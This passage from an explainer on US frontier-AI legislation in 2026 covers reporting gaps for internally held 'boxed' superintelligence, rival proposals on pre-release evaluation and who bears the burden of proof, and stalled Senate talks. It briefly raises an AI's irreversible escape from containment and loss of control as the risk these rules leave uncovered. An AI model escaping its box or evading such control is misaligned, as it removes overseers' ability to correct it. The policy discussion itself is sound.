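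The bill would leave a gap for boxed AI. Developers would have to report on a new model when they make it available to outsiders, which nobody does with a boxed AI. The outside assessments of the largest developers would cover internal use, but a company with less than $50 million in revenue would need neither a framework nor an assessment, however much it spent on AI. A company that did nothing except build a boxed superintelligence might only have to report serious incidents and obey emergency orders. An incident report would come too late if the first incident were an irreversible escape. King wants Congress to cover companies that spend enormous sums before they have any revenue.

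Other proposals differ in what happens when neither side has proved its case. OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluators could not block a release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. In practice, the burden would then fall on the evaluators, and a developer could release a model because the agency had too few staff to finish on time. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory tests for dangers including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He explains that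 Anthropic earlier supported only transparency rules because laws written too soon might miss the most important risks.

Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would put the burden on the developer, but only if the secretary asked. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that the government should set binding standards itself and require independent audits. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

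Even a strict test before release would not settle whether to switch on a superintelligence in its box, because testers have to run the AI to test it. Whoever decides whether to switch it on would have to rely on evidence about the box and experience with weaker AI.
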